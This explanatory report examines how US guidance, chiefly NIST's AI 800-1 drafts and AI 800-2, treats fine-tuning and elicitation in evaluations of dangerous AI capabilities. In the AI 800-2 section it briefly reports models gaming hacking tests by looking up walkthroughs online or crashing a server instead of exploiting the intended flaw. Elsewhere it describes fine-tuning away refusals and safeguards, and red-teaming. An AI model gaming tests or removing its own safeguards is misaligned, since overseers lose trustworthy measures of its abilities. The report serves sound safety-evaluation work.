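# Fine-tuning in US government evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities

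## What fine-tuning tests, and which US bodies set the guidance

Governments and AI companies run capability evaluations on new models to test whether they could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. These evaluations measure what a model can do, rather than what its safeguards let users obtain. Evaluators can test the model as it is, or they can first fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data and changing its parameters. The two approaches can give different results for the same model, so people who run or judge evaluations need to know which one the guidance calls for. In the United States, much of the public guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and standards, and from the small AI testing center inside it.

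### Three reasons a model can fail

DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI built with NIST's testing center. The questions cover subjects such as synthesis procedures, which can be useful to both legitimate laboratories and weapon makers. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 leading models and found accuracy of about 50% in general and about 67% for the best. A model that fails a synthesis question may lack the skill, but it may also have refused to help, or have the knowledge but have been given a badly worded prompt or no access to the software a chemist would use.

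An accuracy score does not show which of these causes led to a failure. In Scale's results, the models answered in most cases even when they recognized a question as dual-use, so refusal probably explains only a minority of the failures. The results do not show whether better prompts, tools or training would have raised the scores.

Evaluators separate the causes of a model's failures through elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance on a task with prompts, tools, more computation or fine-tuning. One common aid is a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. In an invented example, a model faces 100 chemistry questions, gets 30 right and 30 wrong, and declines 40. The evaluators then obtain a version that does not refuse, which gets 48 right. With better prompts and a scaffold, it reaches 60. After further training on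 solved chemistry problems, it reaches 75. All four scores measure the same original model, and each step rules out one explanation for the remaining failures.

| Elicitation | What it can rule out if the model still fails | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts and more attempts | Bad wording, or bad luck on a single try | Refusal, missing tools, missing skill |
| A scaffold with tools | Lack of the tools and memory supplied | Refusal, missing skill |
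| A version of the model that does not refuse | Refusal | Poor prompting, missing tools, missing skill |
| Training on the domain's tasks | A lack of skill that this amount of training on this data could fix | Refusal, if the training left it in place; gaps that better data could close |

The steps work best together. If a model still refuses to answer a question, giving it chemistry software reveals little about its chemistry ability. A model may also refuse less visibly, by giving a vague or incomplete answer that a grader marks as wrong, so counting only explicit refusals can understate how often it refuses.

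If a model succeeds after training on the domain's tasks, the training may have brought out a skill the model already had, or it may have taught a new one. The difference matters to a scientist studying the original model, but less to an evaluator concerned with misuse, provided that a threat actor could obtain the same model, data and computing power and do the same training.

### Two kinds of fine-tuning

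Refusal-removing fine-tuning trains a model on examples of compliance so that it answers requests it would have declined. It is not meant to add skill. Capability fine-tuning trains the model on a domain's tasks to raise its skill there, and usually also requires suitable problems, reliable grading and people who know the field. OpenAI used both methods when it tested gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models.

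Documents on AI testing often use "fine-tuning" for both kinds. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second public draft of its AI 800-1 guidelines, defines fine-tuning as adjusting the parameters of an already trained model by training it on new data. It adds that developers often use the method to adapt a model to a particular task or to modify its behavior mildly, which could describe either kind. NIST does separate the two in the draft's table of risk mitigations, where it warns that a fine-tuning service may let users train a model on data related to dangerous tasks, or reduce how often it refuses dangerous requests. But where NIST recommends fine-tuning to evaluators, it does not specify which kind it means. The draft's glossary has no entry for elicitation either.

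An evaluator who writes "we fine-tuned the model" may therefore have done nothing to raise its skill. Conversely, a model trained extensively on chemistry problems may still refuse to answer the most important questions.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model and fine-tune it, so outside evaluators and threat actors alike can use fine-tuning to remove refusals or add skill. With a closed model, outsiders depend on what the developer offers. This may be a fine-tuning service or a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing. A helpful-only model takes the place of fine-tuning to remove refusals, but testing it does not show how much skill further training could add.

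### Why absence is harder to show than presence

To establish that a model has a capability, evaluators need one sound demonstration. To establish that it lacks the capability, they need grounds for thinking that no method within a threat actor's reach would have worked. Let $s(e)$ be the model's score under elicitation method $e$, let $A$ be the set of methods the threat actor could afford, and let $T$ be the score at which the capability becomes dangerous. The two claims are then:

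- The model has the capability: $s(e) \geq T$ for at least one $e$ in $A$.
- The model lacks the capability: $\max_{e \in A} s(e) < T$.

Evaluators can try only a few members of $A$, so the best score they see is a lower bound on the maximum. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance they measured and what a capable threat actor could obtain. In the invented chemistry case, where the danger level is 70, a team that stopped at 60 would have declared the model safe even though fine-tuning could raise its score to 75. If the team had scored 72 with prompts and tools alone, it would have found the model dangerous without fine-tuning it.

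The set $A$ depends on the threat. In an appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST suggests assessing whether an actor could develop tools, steal a model's weights, fine-tune on private datasets or get around safeguards. A lone novice might manage none of these. An evaluator would struggle to justify excluding fine-tuning from $A$ for an organized group with funding and technical staff, at least when the weights are public.

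An evaluation can also wrongly conclude that a model has a dangerous capability. If the training data overlap with the test questions, a high score may reflect memorization, and NIST advises evaluators to avoid such overlap and to measure how much remains. NIST also cautions that cheap benchmarks may suggest a danger that more realistic tests do not confirm.

NIST offers a less expensive way to support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Evaluators can start with inexpensive tests and move to more expensive ones if the results are inconclusive or point to a risk. In one of NIST's examples, they test whether a model can spot security flaws in short pieces of code, which is much easier than finding vulnerabilities in realistic software. A model that cannot do the easy task is unlikely to manage the hard one. This inference is sensible, but it holds only if the model failed the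 easy task because it lacked the ability. Refusals and poor prompts can cause failures on easy tests as well as hard ones, so evaluators still need to do enough elicitation to rule out those causes.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute, which wrote AI 800-1, began in November 2023 after President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Section 4.1 of the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines to enable developers to run red-teaming tests, which are structured attempts to find flaws in an AI system. NIST cited the order, the National AI Initiative Act and an October 2024 national security memorandum as bases for AI 800-1.

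NIST also took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the order, and two parts of that definition bear on fine-tuning. It covers models that show high performance at seriously dangerous tasks and models that "could be easily modified" to show it, even if they don't when released. It also covers such models when the developer ships them with safeguards, so refusing dangerous requests does not exempt a model.

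The institute released the second draft of AI 800-1 on 15 January 2025. NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, described the contents as voluntary best practices. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page last updated on 17 January 2025, listed AI 800-1 as a second public draft and gave 15 March as the deadline for comments. On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had been one of the draft's foundations. The guidelines were already voluntary, so the revocation did not change whether developers had to follow them.

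Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then remade the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The two terms have the same legal meaning for now, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) that autumn, but its earlier model assessments carry the name CAISI.

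NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the center's mandate as of November 2026. CAISI is to help develop guidelines and voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Those evaluations focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also assesses foreign models, including their security vulnerabilities. The mandate specifies what CAISI should test but not how, and it does not mention fine-tuning.

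Other parts of the government now also test models. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, national security agencies are building a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement for lacking outside validation. Participating developers give the government access to models that meet the standard for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it at the time, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework includes fine-tuning.

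CAISI's position was uncertain at the end of 2026. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had reported a plan to transfer three senior CAISI officials. CAISI still issues guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, which CAISI produced with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

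### Four strengths of expectation

People who say that US guidance "requires" fine-tuning may have any of four things in mind, and they differ greatly in force.

Neither AI 800-1 nor Executive Order 14409 imposes a legal duty on developers, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026 would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models before release, for a 30-day review that the government could extend by another 30 days. The bill was still at the committee stage that month. Another bill, which the House Science Committee advanced in June, would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

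A contractual or published commitment binds a company because the company made it. Examples include CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the safety frameworks that developers publish, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, but Arnold & Porter point out that such promises can, over time, shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

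AI 800-1 is a set of recommendations that evaluators are not required to follow, and it has even less authority because it is a draft. It can still influence developers, since those who depart from it may have to explain why to a customer, an auditor or a journalist.

Observed practice is what evaluators actually do. If CAISI fine-tunes a model before testing it, that shows the step is feasible and that CAISI thought it worth doing, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to do the same. Practice is also the hardest of the four for outsiders to determine. A published report may leave out part of the method, and since CAISI stopped publishing its assessments, its most recent tests provide no evidence either way.

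## What the two drafts of NIST AI 800-1 ask evaluators to do

The US AI Safety Institute published two drafts of NIST AI 800-1, which differ on fine-tuning. In the first, from July 2024, the institute treated fine-tuning as something people might do to a model once they had access to it, and never listed it as a step in testing. In the second, from January 2025, the institute recommended fine-tuning to evaluators as one way to get a model's best performance.

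Both drafts set out seven objectives for managing the risk that someone will deliberately misuse a model. Each objective contains practices, and each practice has numbered recommendations and a list of things to document. Capability evaluations fall under Practice 4.1, under the objective on measurement.

### The July 2024 draft

The July draft came out 270 days after President Biden issued Executive Order 14110. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools 270 Days Following President Biden's* described the draft's contents as "voluntary best practices" and invited comments until 9 September 2024. In the draft's introduction, NIST called them guidelines and left out the word "voluntary".

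Recommendation 6 of Practice 4.1 was the closest the draft came to a rule on elicitation. NIST asked evaluators to assess what a threat actor could achieve with access to the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the ability to connect the model to other tools. It also asked them to test systems "reasonably optimized for performance on the evaluation task". If a threat actor could put more effort into optimizing the system than the evaluators had, NIST asked the evaluators to account explicitly for the resulting uncertainty.

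Evaluators could reasonably have disagreed about whether this called for fine-tuning. Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it, so a test of what such a person could achieve seems incomplete without fine-tuning. But the recommendation mentions no aid except tools, and a team that had written good prompts and built a capable scaffold could fairly have called its system "reasonably optimized".

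Elsewhere in the July draft, NIST did discuss fine-tuning, in connection with decisions about release. It warned that letting customers fine-tune a model through an API, the interface by which outside software uses the model, "can significantly limit options to prevent jailbreaking", which means getting a model to act against its designer's intentions. NIST also suggested training models so that later fine-tuning is less able to remove their safeguards. However, it did not instruct developers to measure how fine-tuning affects a model's capabilities.

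### What changed in January 2025

NIST says more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the July draft. One commenter, the AI Alliance, a coalition that supports open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations, but that does not show who prompted the change on fine-tuning. NIST's public list of key updates does not mention that change. It covers new appendices on measurement and on specific dangers, more emphasis on marginal risk, changes to make the guidelines useful to developers of open models, and advice for companies other than the original developer.

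| Point | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Effort expected | Test systems that are "reasonably optimized" | "Maximize" performance |
| Methods named | Integration with other tools | Prompts, scaffolding, fine-tuning or other means |
| Threat actor assumed | Someone who has the model's weights | Whoever appears in the developer's threat profiles |
| If a threat actor could do more than the evaluators did | Account explicitly for the uncertainty | Account for the gap when interpreting results |
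| Limits on the advice | Practices may not suit every context | Neither practices nor recommendations may suit every case |
| "Voluntary" | In the announcement | In the announcement and the introduction |
| Appendices on specific dangers | None | Chemical and biological misuse; cyber misuse |

The January draft is clearer about methods and sets a higher target for effort. But NIST also added a caution about how far its recommendations apply and dropped the assumption that the threat actor has the model's weights.

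The January draft drops the July draft's assumption that an attacker has the model's weights, which could matter as much as the new mention of fine-tuning. Evaluators previously had to imagine such an attacker even if the developer planned to keep the weights secret. In the January draft, they compare their own effort with that of a threat actor the developer has identified. Under Practice 1.2, developers draw up threat profiles before they train a model. Each profile names an actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the model capabilities relevant to each task, and the harm itself. Practice 3.1 separately covers whether someone might steal the weights.

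An evaluation without fine-tuning will seem complete if none of the developer's threat profiles includes an actor who could fine-tune the model, so anyone judging the evaluation should read the threat profiles before the test results. A developer can justify leaving out such actors if it protects the weights well and sells no fine-tuning service, but not once the weights are public.

The January draft covers only marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond existing models and tools, so evaluators need a baseline. If they fine-tune the new model but test the older one with prompts alone, some of the difference between the scores will come from the fine-tuning. A fair comparison requires similar elicitation for both models. NIST suggests that cyber evaluators equalize the cost of running different models, but it does not extend this advice to training.

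### Practice 4.1 in the January 2025 draft

Practice 4.1 contains eight recommendations. Seven are plain instructions, and the other, on starting with inexpensive tests, begins with "consider". Several affect fine-tuning even though they do not mention it.

Under Recommendation 1, developers should evaluate capabilities during training, after training, and once the model is part of a larger system. If a developer tests the model before training it to refuse, refusals will not hide its capabilities, and evaluators may not need to fine-tune it to remove refusals at that stage. But the early version may lack capabilities that the model gains later, so its score cannot be used in place of the finished model's score.

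Recommendation 6, on avoiding overlap between training and test data, is harder to follow when evaluators fine-tune, because they add their own training data, often on the subject of the test. The recommendation covers this data as well as the developer's original training data.

In recommendation 7, NIST asks evaluators to account for how immature their methods are. In recommendation 8, it asks them to compare their measurements with real-world observations of "proxy models", models already in use that may have similar capabilities. Evaluators could use these observations to judge whether fine-tuning is worthwhile. If outsiders have fine-tuned a similar model and greatly improved its performance in the same field, a score from prompting alone deserves little confidence.

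In recommendation 4, NIST tells evaluators to maximize the model's performance on the test tasks "by adjusting prompts, software scaffolding, fine-tuning the model, or other means". Much of the argument over whether NIST expects fine-tuning is about how to read "maximize" together with "or".

The list of methods uses "or", so evaluators need not use them all. But the goal is to "maximize", and an evaluator who leaves out a method that would have raised the score has not done that. In the invented chemistry case, the team that stopped at 60 had used two of the methods that NIST names, but fine-tuning would have raised the score to 75. If fine-tuning had left the score at 60, skipping it would have done no harm. Evaluators seldom know in advance whether fine-tuning will raise the score, so they have to try it or find evidence from a comparable model.

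Taken literally, recommendation 4 also has no limit. Another month of training or another thousand expert-written examples might always raise the score a little, and NIST does not say when evaluators may stop. Recommendation 5 makes this workable. If a threat actor could apply more resources than the evaluators did, the evaluators should "account for that gap when interpreting evaluation results".

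The corresponding sentence in the July draft referred only to effort. NIST later added a reference to resources, which covers what capability fine-tuning requires, such as computing power, specialist data and experts' time. A small evaluation team may work as hard as a well-funded group and still lack these.

Recommendation 5 does not rule out skipping fine-tuning and making an allowance for it afterwards, because NIST does not distinguish between a gap that evaluators could not close and one that they chose to leave open. But evaluators who have never fine-tuned the model, and have no results from a similar one, will have little idea how large the allowance should be. NIST leaves it to the organization to decide how to quantify the gap and how to combine it with a margin of safety.

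### Red-teaming and safeguards

Two other parts of the main text can lead to fine-tuning indirectly. In Practice 4.2, which covers red-teaming of a model's safeguards, NIST advises developers to consider every level of access a threat actor might have, from a limited API to the parameters themselves, and to find the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. A team with access to the parameters can fine-tune the model, and an obvious use would be to remove its refusals.

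NIST also suggests that developers consider testing the model without safeguards. Its table of risk mitigations includes refusal training, so a helpful-only model would largely fit this description. This is the closest NIST comes to recommending a test of a helpful-only model, but it only suggests that developers "consider" such testing, and the suggestion appears in the practice on safeguards, not in Practice 4.1.

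The other route begins with a safeguard that developers might claim to have. In the same table, NIST lists training methods that make it harder for later fine-tuning to remove a model's protections. Practice 5.1 then tells developers to gather evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it. A developer who claims that a model resists such fine-tuning can hardly provide that evidence unless someone tries to fine-tune the protections away. This is a stronger case for fine-tuning than anything in Practice 4.1, though it applies only to developers who make the claim. The test would also measure only the strength of the safeguard, not the model's underlying skill.

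### The cyber appendix

NIST defines "elicitation" in the cyber appendix, though the word does not appear in Practice 4.1. It means efforts to maximize a model's performance through methods such as "improving prompts, using more performant agent scaffolds, or fine-tuning". The purpose is for evaluators to use the model about as effectively as the relevant threat actors could. NIST calls elicitation a key consideration, especially for tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions with tools.

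NIST then suggests that evaluators prepare a development set, a group of tasks similar to those in the test but separate from them. They would try different prompts and agent designs on this set, read transcripts to learn why the model failed, address those causes, and choose the scaffold that works best. They would then run the chosen system on the test set. The two sets are separate because if evaluators kept adjusting a system until it solved the test tasks, its final score would partly reflect their knowledge of those tasks.

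The advice on tools is that evaluators can give the agent what a human expert would use, such as a debugger or decompiler, and list the available tools in the prompt. They can also read transcripts to find tools the agent tried to use but did not have, and install them before the next run.

NIST gives no comparable advice on fine-tuning. It presents the development set as a way to choose a scaffold and does not discuss training on it. Keeping the test set separate matters even more in fine-tuning, because training can store answers in the model's parameters. A team that fine-tunes needs training material, other tasks for choosing between training runs, and a test set used for neither. NIST does not suggest how much data or computing power to use for training, or when to stop. Its advice on costs covers running the model, for example with more attempts or longer reasoning, but not training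 it.

NIST says that elicitation can greatly improve performance, and it points to research results and to agents tailored to cyber tasks. The published examples it cites are mainly about agents, so they support the case for better scaffolds and tools more directly than the case for fine-tuning.

NIST also recognizes that a test with a deadline cannot match the work that attackers and security researchers everywhere will do to adapt a model after its release. It suggests that organizations use evidence to estimate how much capability further elicitation might add, and use a larger estimate if the model is so different from its predecessors that existing scaffolds may not suit it. This applies recommendation 5 to cyber evaluations. It implies that even a team that has done its own fine-tuning should expect others to get better results eventually.

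### The chemical and biological appendix

In the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST lists fine-tuning among a threat actor's possible abilities. NIST also warns that filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data has limits, because someone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model on that material.

However, NIST's guidance on evaluation methods does not include fine-tuning in its list of augmentations that may improve a model's performance. It lists three: retrieval, which lets the model look up specialist reference material; more inference compute, the processing power a model uses while answering, which allows longer reasoning or more attempts; and access to tools and outside systems.

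The advice on uplift studies, which compare what people can achieve with and without a model's help, has the same omission. NIST suggests giving participants time to get used to the model and learn to write prompts. It does not suggest giving any of them a fine-tuned version, even when the threat profile describes an organized group that could make one.

This could lead a developer to underestimate a model's biological capabilities. Suppose the developer filters data on dangerous viruses out of the training set, and the model then performs poorly on virology questions, even with tools and reference material. An actor who trained the model on the missing data might still restore much of the skill, a weakness of filtering that NIST describes. The developer could test for this directly only with capability fine-tuning.

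The omission does not show that NIST decided against fine-tuning. NIST says that the appendix complements the main text, so recommendation 4 still applies to chemical and biological tests. The appendix introduces the augmentations with "including", which leaves room for others. NIST warns in both appendices that some section numbers and cross-references may not match the main document, which suggests that it had not fully reconciled the parts when it released the draft. The appendix also contains some of the best support for fine-tuning. NIST advises organizations there to test different configurations of a model, to err on the side of caution when results conflict, and to avoid wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

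Still, a biosecurity team that works from this appendix alone could follow every suggestion on evaluation methods without considering fine-tuning, while a cyber team would find it in the definition of elicitation. Differences between the two fields do not explain this, because anyone with a model's weights can train the model on biological data as well as on code.

Another suggestion in the appendix could lead a developer to skip fine-tuning for a new model. NIST allows developers to compare a model with an older one whose risks they understand better. In its example, laboratory studies have shown that model A helps people produce viruses. Model B does much worse than model A on questions about fixing laboratory problems, so the developer may conclude that model B's risk is manageable. Such comparisons save a great deal of money, and NIST recommends them especially to organizations with few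 resources. The conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that fine-tuning would not help model B much more than model A. That assumption could easily be wrong if model B did badly because its developer had filtered the training data.

Another appendix, on the characteristics of measurement tasks, covers test environments, grading and how a test relates to real misuse, but not fine-tuning.

### Whether the documentation would show it

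For Practice 4.1, NIST lists three things developers could document: the tasks and results, with a sample of the data; each evaluation's method; and an analysis of how the tests relate to the capabilities and misuse risks in question, including uncertainties and limitations.

NIST asks for a description of the method that is detailed enough to reproduce the evaluation. That description should reveal any fine-tuning, because nobody can reproduce a fine-tuned model's score without knowing about the training. However, NIST's examples of such details are data collection, preprocessing, prompts, inference parameters and evaluator models. They do not include fine-tuning or the scaffold. A developer who used the examples as a checklist could omit the training data and settings and believe that the description was complete.

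It is harder to tell when evaluators did not fine-tune. If a report describes only prompts and inference parameters, the team may not have fine-tuned the model, or it may have done so and left it out of the report. The item on limitations should settle this, since the absence of fine-tuning is a limitation whenever a threat actor could have done it. But NIST does not ask developers to record how their effort and resources compared with a threat actor's, even though recommendation 5 depends on that comparison. The documentation for red-teaming is better in this respect because it covers the team's resources, level of access and available time.

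The appendices help a little. For cyber evaluations, NIST encourages organizations to report ablation experiments on their elicitation techniques, in which researchers remove one component at a time and measure how the result changes. A team that reported its score with and without fine-tuning would show that it had fine-tuned the model and how much this added. For chemical and biological evaluations, NIST suggests reporting which tools the model had, how many runs the team conducted and which inference parameters it used. A developer can report all of this without mentioning fine-tuning.

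Outsiders may not see this documentation. In the July draft, NIST described it as information that developers could share with the public or with selected parties. In the January draft, NIST says that it may also be kept as an internal record, and that developers may need to restrict sensitive details, for example by giving them only to national security authorities. Practice 7.1 encourages developers to publish their evaluation methods in as much detail as safety allows. Even so, a public report that doesn't mention fine-tuning is weak evidence that the evaluators did none, and readers would have to ask them to find out.

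### Does NIST expect fine-tuning?

AI 800-1 does not legally require fine-tuning. NIST calls the guidelines voluntary in the first sentence of the January draft. It presents the practices and recommendations as examples of how organizations can meet the objectives in a way they consider appropriate and proportionate to the risk. It adds that recommendations "may not be appropriate in all cases", a caution missing from the July draft's definition of a recommendation. It also says that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources.

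Some of the confusion may come from how others have classified the document. The policy database Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* entry on AI 800-1 lists the policy instrument as "Testing requirement". The label describes the policy's subject reasonably well, but a reader who saw only the label could wrongly think the document is binding.

There is a good case that a developer who chooses to follow the January draft should treat fine-tuning as the default. NIST tells evaluators to maximize performance, without softening the instruction with "consider", and fine-tuning is one of only three methods it names. Evaluators who never modify a model also have little direct evidence about whether it "could be easily modified", a phrase from the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

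But a default of this kind would sometimes require pointless work, because evaluators already have their answer if a model reaches the danger level with prompts alone. It also fits poorly with recommendation 2, which advises starting with inexpensive tests. The part of the definition about modification is also limited to models that someone could modify "easily". That word describes fine-tuning an open-weight model to remove its refusals better than it describes long, expensive training on specialist data.

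Recommendation 4 asks evaluators to do more than pick any one method from its list. Otherwise, a team that rewrote one prompt and stopped would have followed it, which cannot be what NIST meant by "maximize". Recommendation 5 would also have little purpose if evaluators could ignore the methods that a threat actor would use. However, the "or" in recommendation 4 and the lack of any advice on how to fine-tune do support reading fine-tuning as just one option.

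The text is best read as asking evaluators to fine-tune when doing so would probably raise the score and a relevant threat actor could do the same. On this reading, evaluators who don't fine-tune should either have a reason to think that one of these conditions is missing or allow for the lack of fine-tuning when they interpret the results. This accounts for both "maximize" and "or" in the text, and it explains why recommendation 5 follows recommendation 4. It is still an interpretation, because NIST never states these conditions together.

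NIST also says that organizations using alternative practices can document them in similar detail and give a rationale for why they "match or exceed the efficacy of provided practices". This passage covers whole practices rather than individual recommendations, and NIST uses "can" rather than "should". Still, a developer that skips fine-tuning and wants to claim that it followed the January draft would be wise to write down the reason.

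The expectation also applies more strongly to developers than to outside evaluators. NIST wrote the practices mainly for the companies that first develop a model, which have the weights and can train them as they like. It encourages outside evaluators to use the documentation provisions, but they may be unable to fine-tune a closed model. For them, recommendation 5 is the most relevant. They can report what they tested, say that the developer gave them no means to train the model, and avoid concluding from prompts alone that it lacks a capability.

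The second public draft of NIST AI 800-1 recommends maximizing a model's performance and names fine-tuning as one way to do so. The July 2024 draft did not recommend fine-tuning by name. Because the guidance is voluntary, it is false to say that NIST requires fine-tuning. "NIST recommends fine-tuning" is acceptable shorthand if the context makes the voluntary status clear.

### An unfinished document

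The Federal Register notice *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* invited comments on the January 2025 draft under Executive Order 14110. The order had been revoked by the time NIST updated its announcement on 4 February 2025, but NIST kept the comment period open.

Little seems to have happened since then. In December 2025, Digital Policy Alert still listed the end of the comment period as the latest event. In March 2026, NIST's announcement still described the document as a second draft. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), a news article with an update note from March 2026, describes the draft as an active initiative as of 14 August 2025. This is a secondary source, and the draft's status on that date is weak evidence of later plans.

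None of these records mentions a final version, a replacement or a withdrawal. As of December 2026, AI 800-1 is therefore best described as a second public draft that NIST is not known to have finished or withdrawn. The records are too old to rule out a later change, so anyone who relies on the draft in a contract or audit should confirm its status with NIST and cite it by version and date. A final version could keep recommendation 4 as it is, explain when fine-tuning is necessary, or drop it from the list.

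## What NIST's 2026 benchmark guidance and the international practice document add

In AI 800-1, NIST asks evaluators to maximize a model's performance but gives little advice on how to run the tests. Two documents from 2026 supply much of that advice for automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. CAISI wrote the first, a draft called NIST AI 800-2. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, published the second, *Best Practice*, in July 2026 and based it partly on CAISI's draft. *Best Practice* describes in detail how to improve a model's results through prompts and settings, but never mentions fine-tuning. CAISI's announcement of AI 800-2 doesn't mention fine-tuning either.

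### The scope and steps of AI 800-2

CAISI released AI 800-2 as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a later version, and the international network was still citing the initial draft in July. CAISI's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. CAISI wrote them mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or independently test AI systems. They cover benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for language models and agents. CAISI cautions that benchmarks cannot meet every objective, and it expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

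The draft divides an evaluation into three stages. In the first, evaluators decide what to measure and how to use the results, and then choose a benchmark. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI wants evaluators to record whether the benchmark measures the capability directly or is only a proxy. A set of chemistry questions, for example, is a proxy for the ability to help someone make a weapon.

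NIST also writes in this stage that "high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best- or worst-case behavior", as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). In a test for dangerous capabilities, the model's best performance is the worst case for the public, so this passage allows evaluators to aim for the highest score they can get. The passage is weaker than AI 800-1, in which NIST tells evaluators to aim for that score.

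In the second stage, evaluators design a protocol, run the test and fix any errors. The Princeton researchers list the draft's four principles for the protocol: comparability, external validity (how well test conditions match real use), cost control and performance optimization. The international network calls the last of these "capability elicitation." Evaluators should also document their settings. dcod.ch's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026) mentions temperature (how random a model's answers are) and reasoning effort (how much it reasons before answering).

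Internet access is a particularly important setting because a model may look up the answers. CAISI has described models that found walkthroughs for hacking challenges online, and others that crashed a server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Such cheating inflates scores, so evaluators need to read transcripts before they claim a model has a capability.

The third stage covers analysis and reporting. NIST asks evaluators to state the uncertainty in their results, to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and to limit their claims to what the benchmark tested. It also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format or the task environment. A score can therefore have a narrow margin of error even when a better prompt would have changed it a lot.

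Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* describes another NIST publication, AI 800-3, which separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Both figures describe the model under the setup the evaluators chose, so these better statistics still do not account for the elicitation gap.

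CAISI's announcement, the Princeton researchers' discussion of the AI 800-2 draft, and the network's account of performance optimization do not mention fine-tuning. None of these reproduces the whole draft, so it may mention fine-tuning elsewhere, and anyone who wants to cite its omission should search the full text first. AI 800-2 cites the older draft, AI 800-1, and CAISI did not present the new draft as a replacement, so AI 800-1's recommendation to maximize performance, with fine-tuning as one method, still stands.

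### A standard setup or the strongest one for each model

Making scores comparable can conflict with getting the best performance from each model. If evaluators give every model the same prompt, tools and settings, they can compare the scores directly, but the shared setup may suit some models badly. Tuning the setup to each model tells evaluators more about what each can do, but the differences between scores will partly reflect how well they did the tuning.

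In an invented case, evaluators test two models on chemistry questions, and a score of 70 would indicate danger.

| Setup | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt and settings for both | 62 | 55 |
| Best prompt and settings found for each | 66 | 78 |

With the standard setup, model A leads and neither model seems dangerous. But model B often misreads the shared prompt and runs out of room to reason. When the evaluators fix both problems, model B overtakes model A and passes the danger level. The first row would help a company that plans to use that exact prompt in a product. The second row is more relevant to misuse, because a threat actor can use whichever prompt works best.

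The network handles the conflict by separating how evaluators grade answers from how they obtain them. Grading should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings can differ when the goal is to learn what a model is capable of, because a prompt poorly suited to a model shows "little about what that model could do if prompted appropriately".

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, separates benchmarking from red-teaming more sharply in *A Starter Guide For Evals*. It advises benchmark designers to interact with the model as little as possible, so that the test is not fitted to one model, and leaves estimating potential danger to red-teaming. The network's approach is more practical for a small team, which can use one benchmark for both purposes if it reports the two scores separately.

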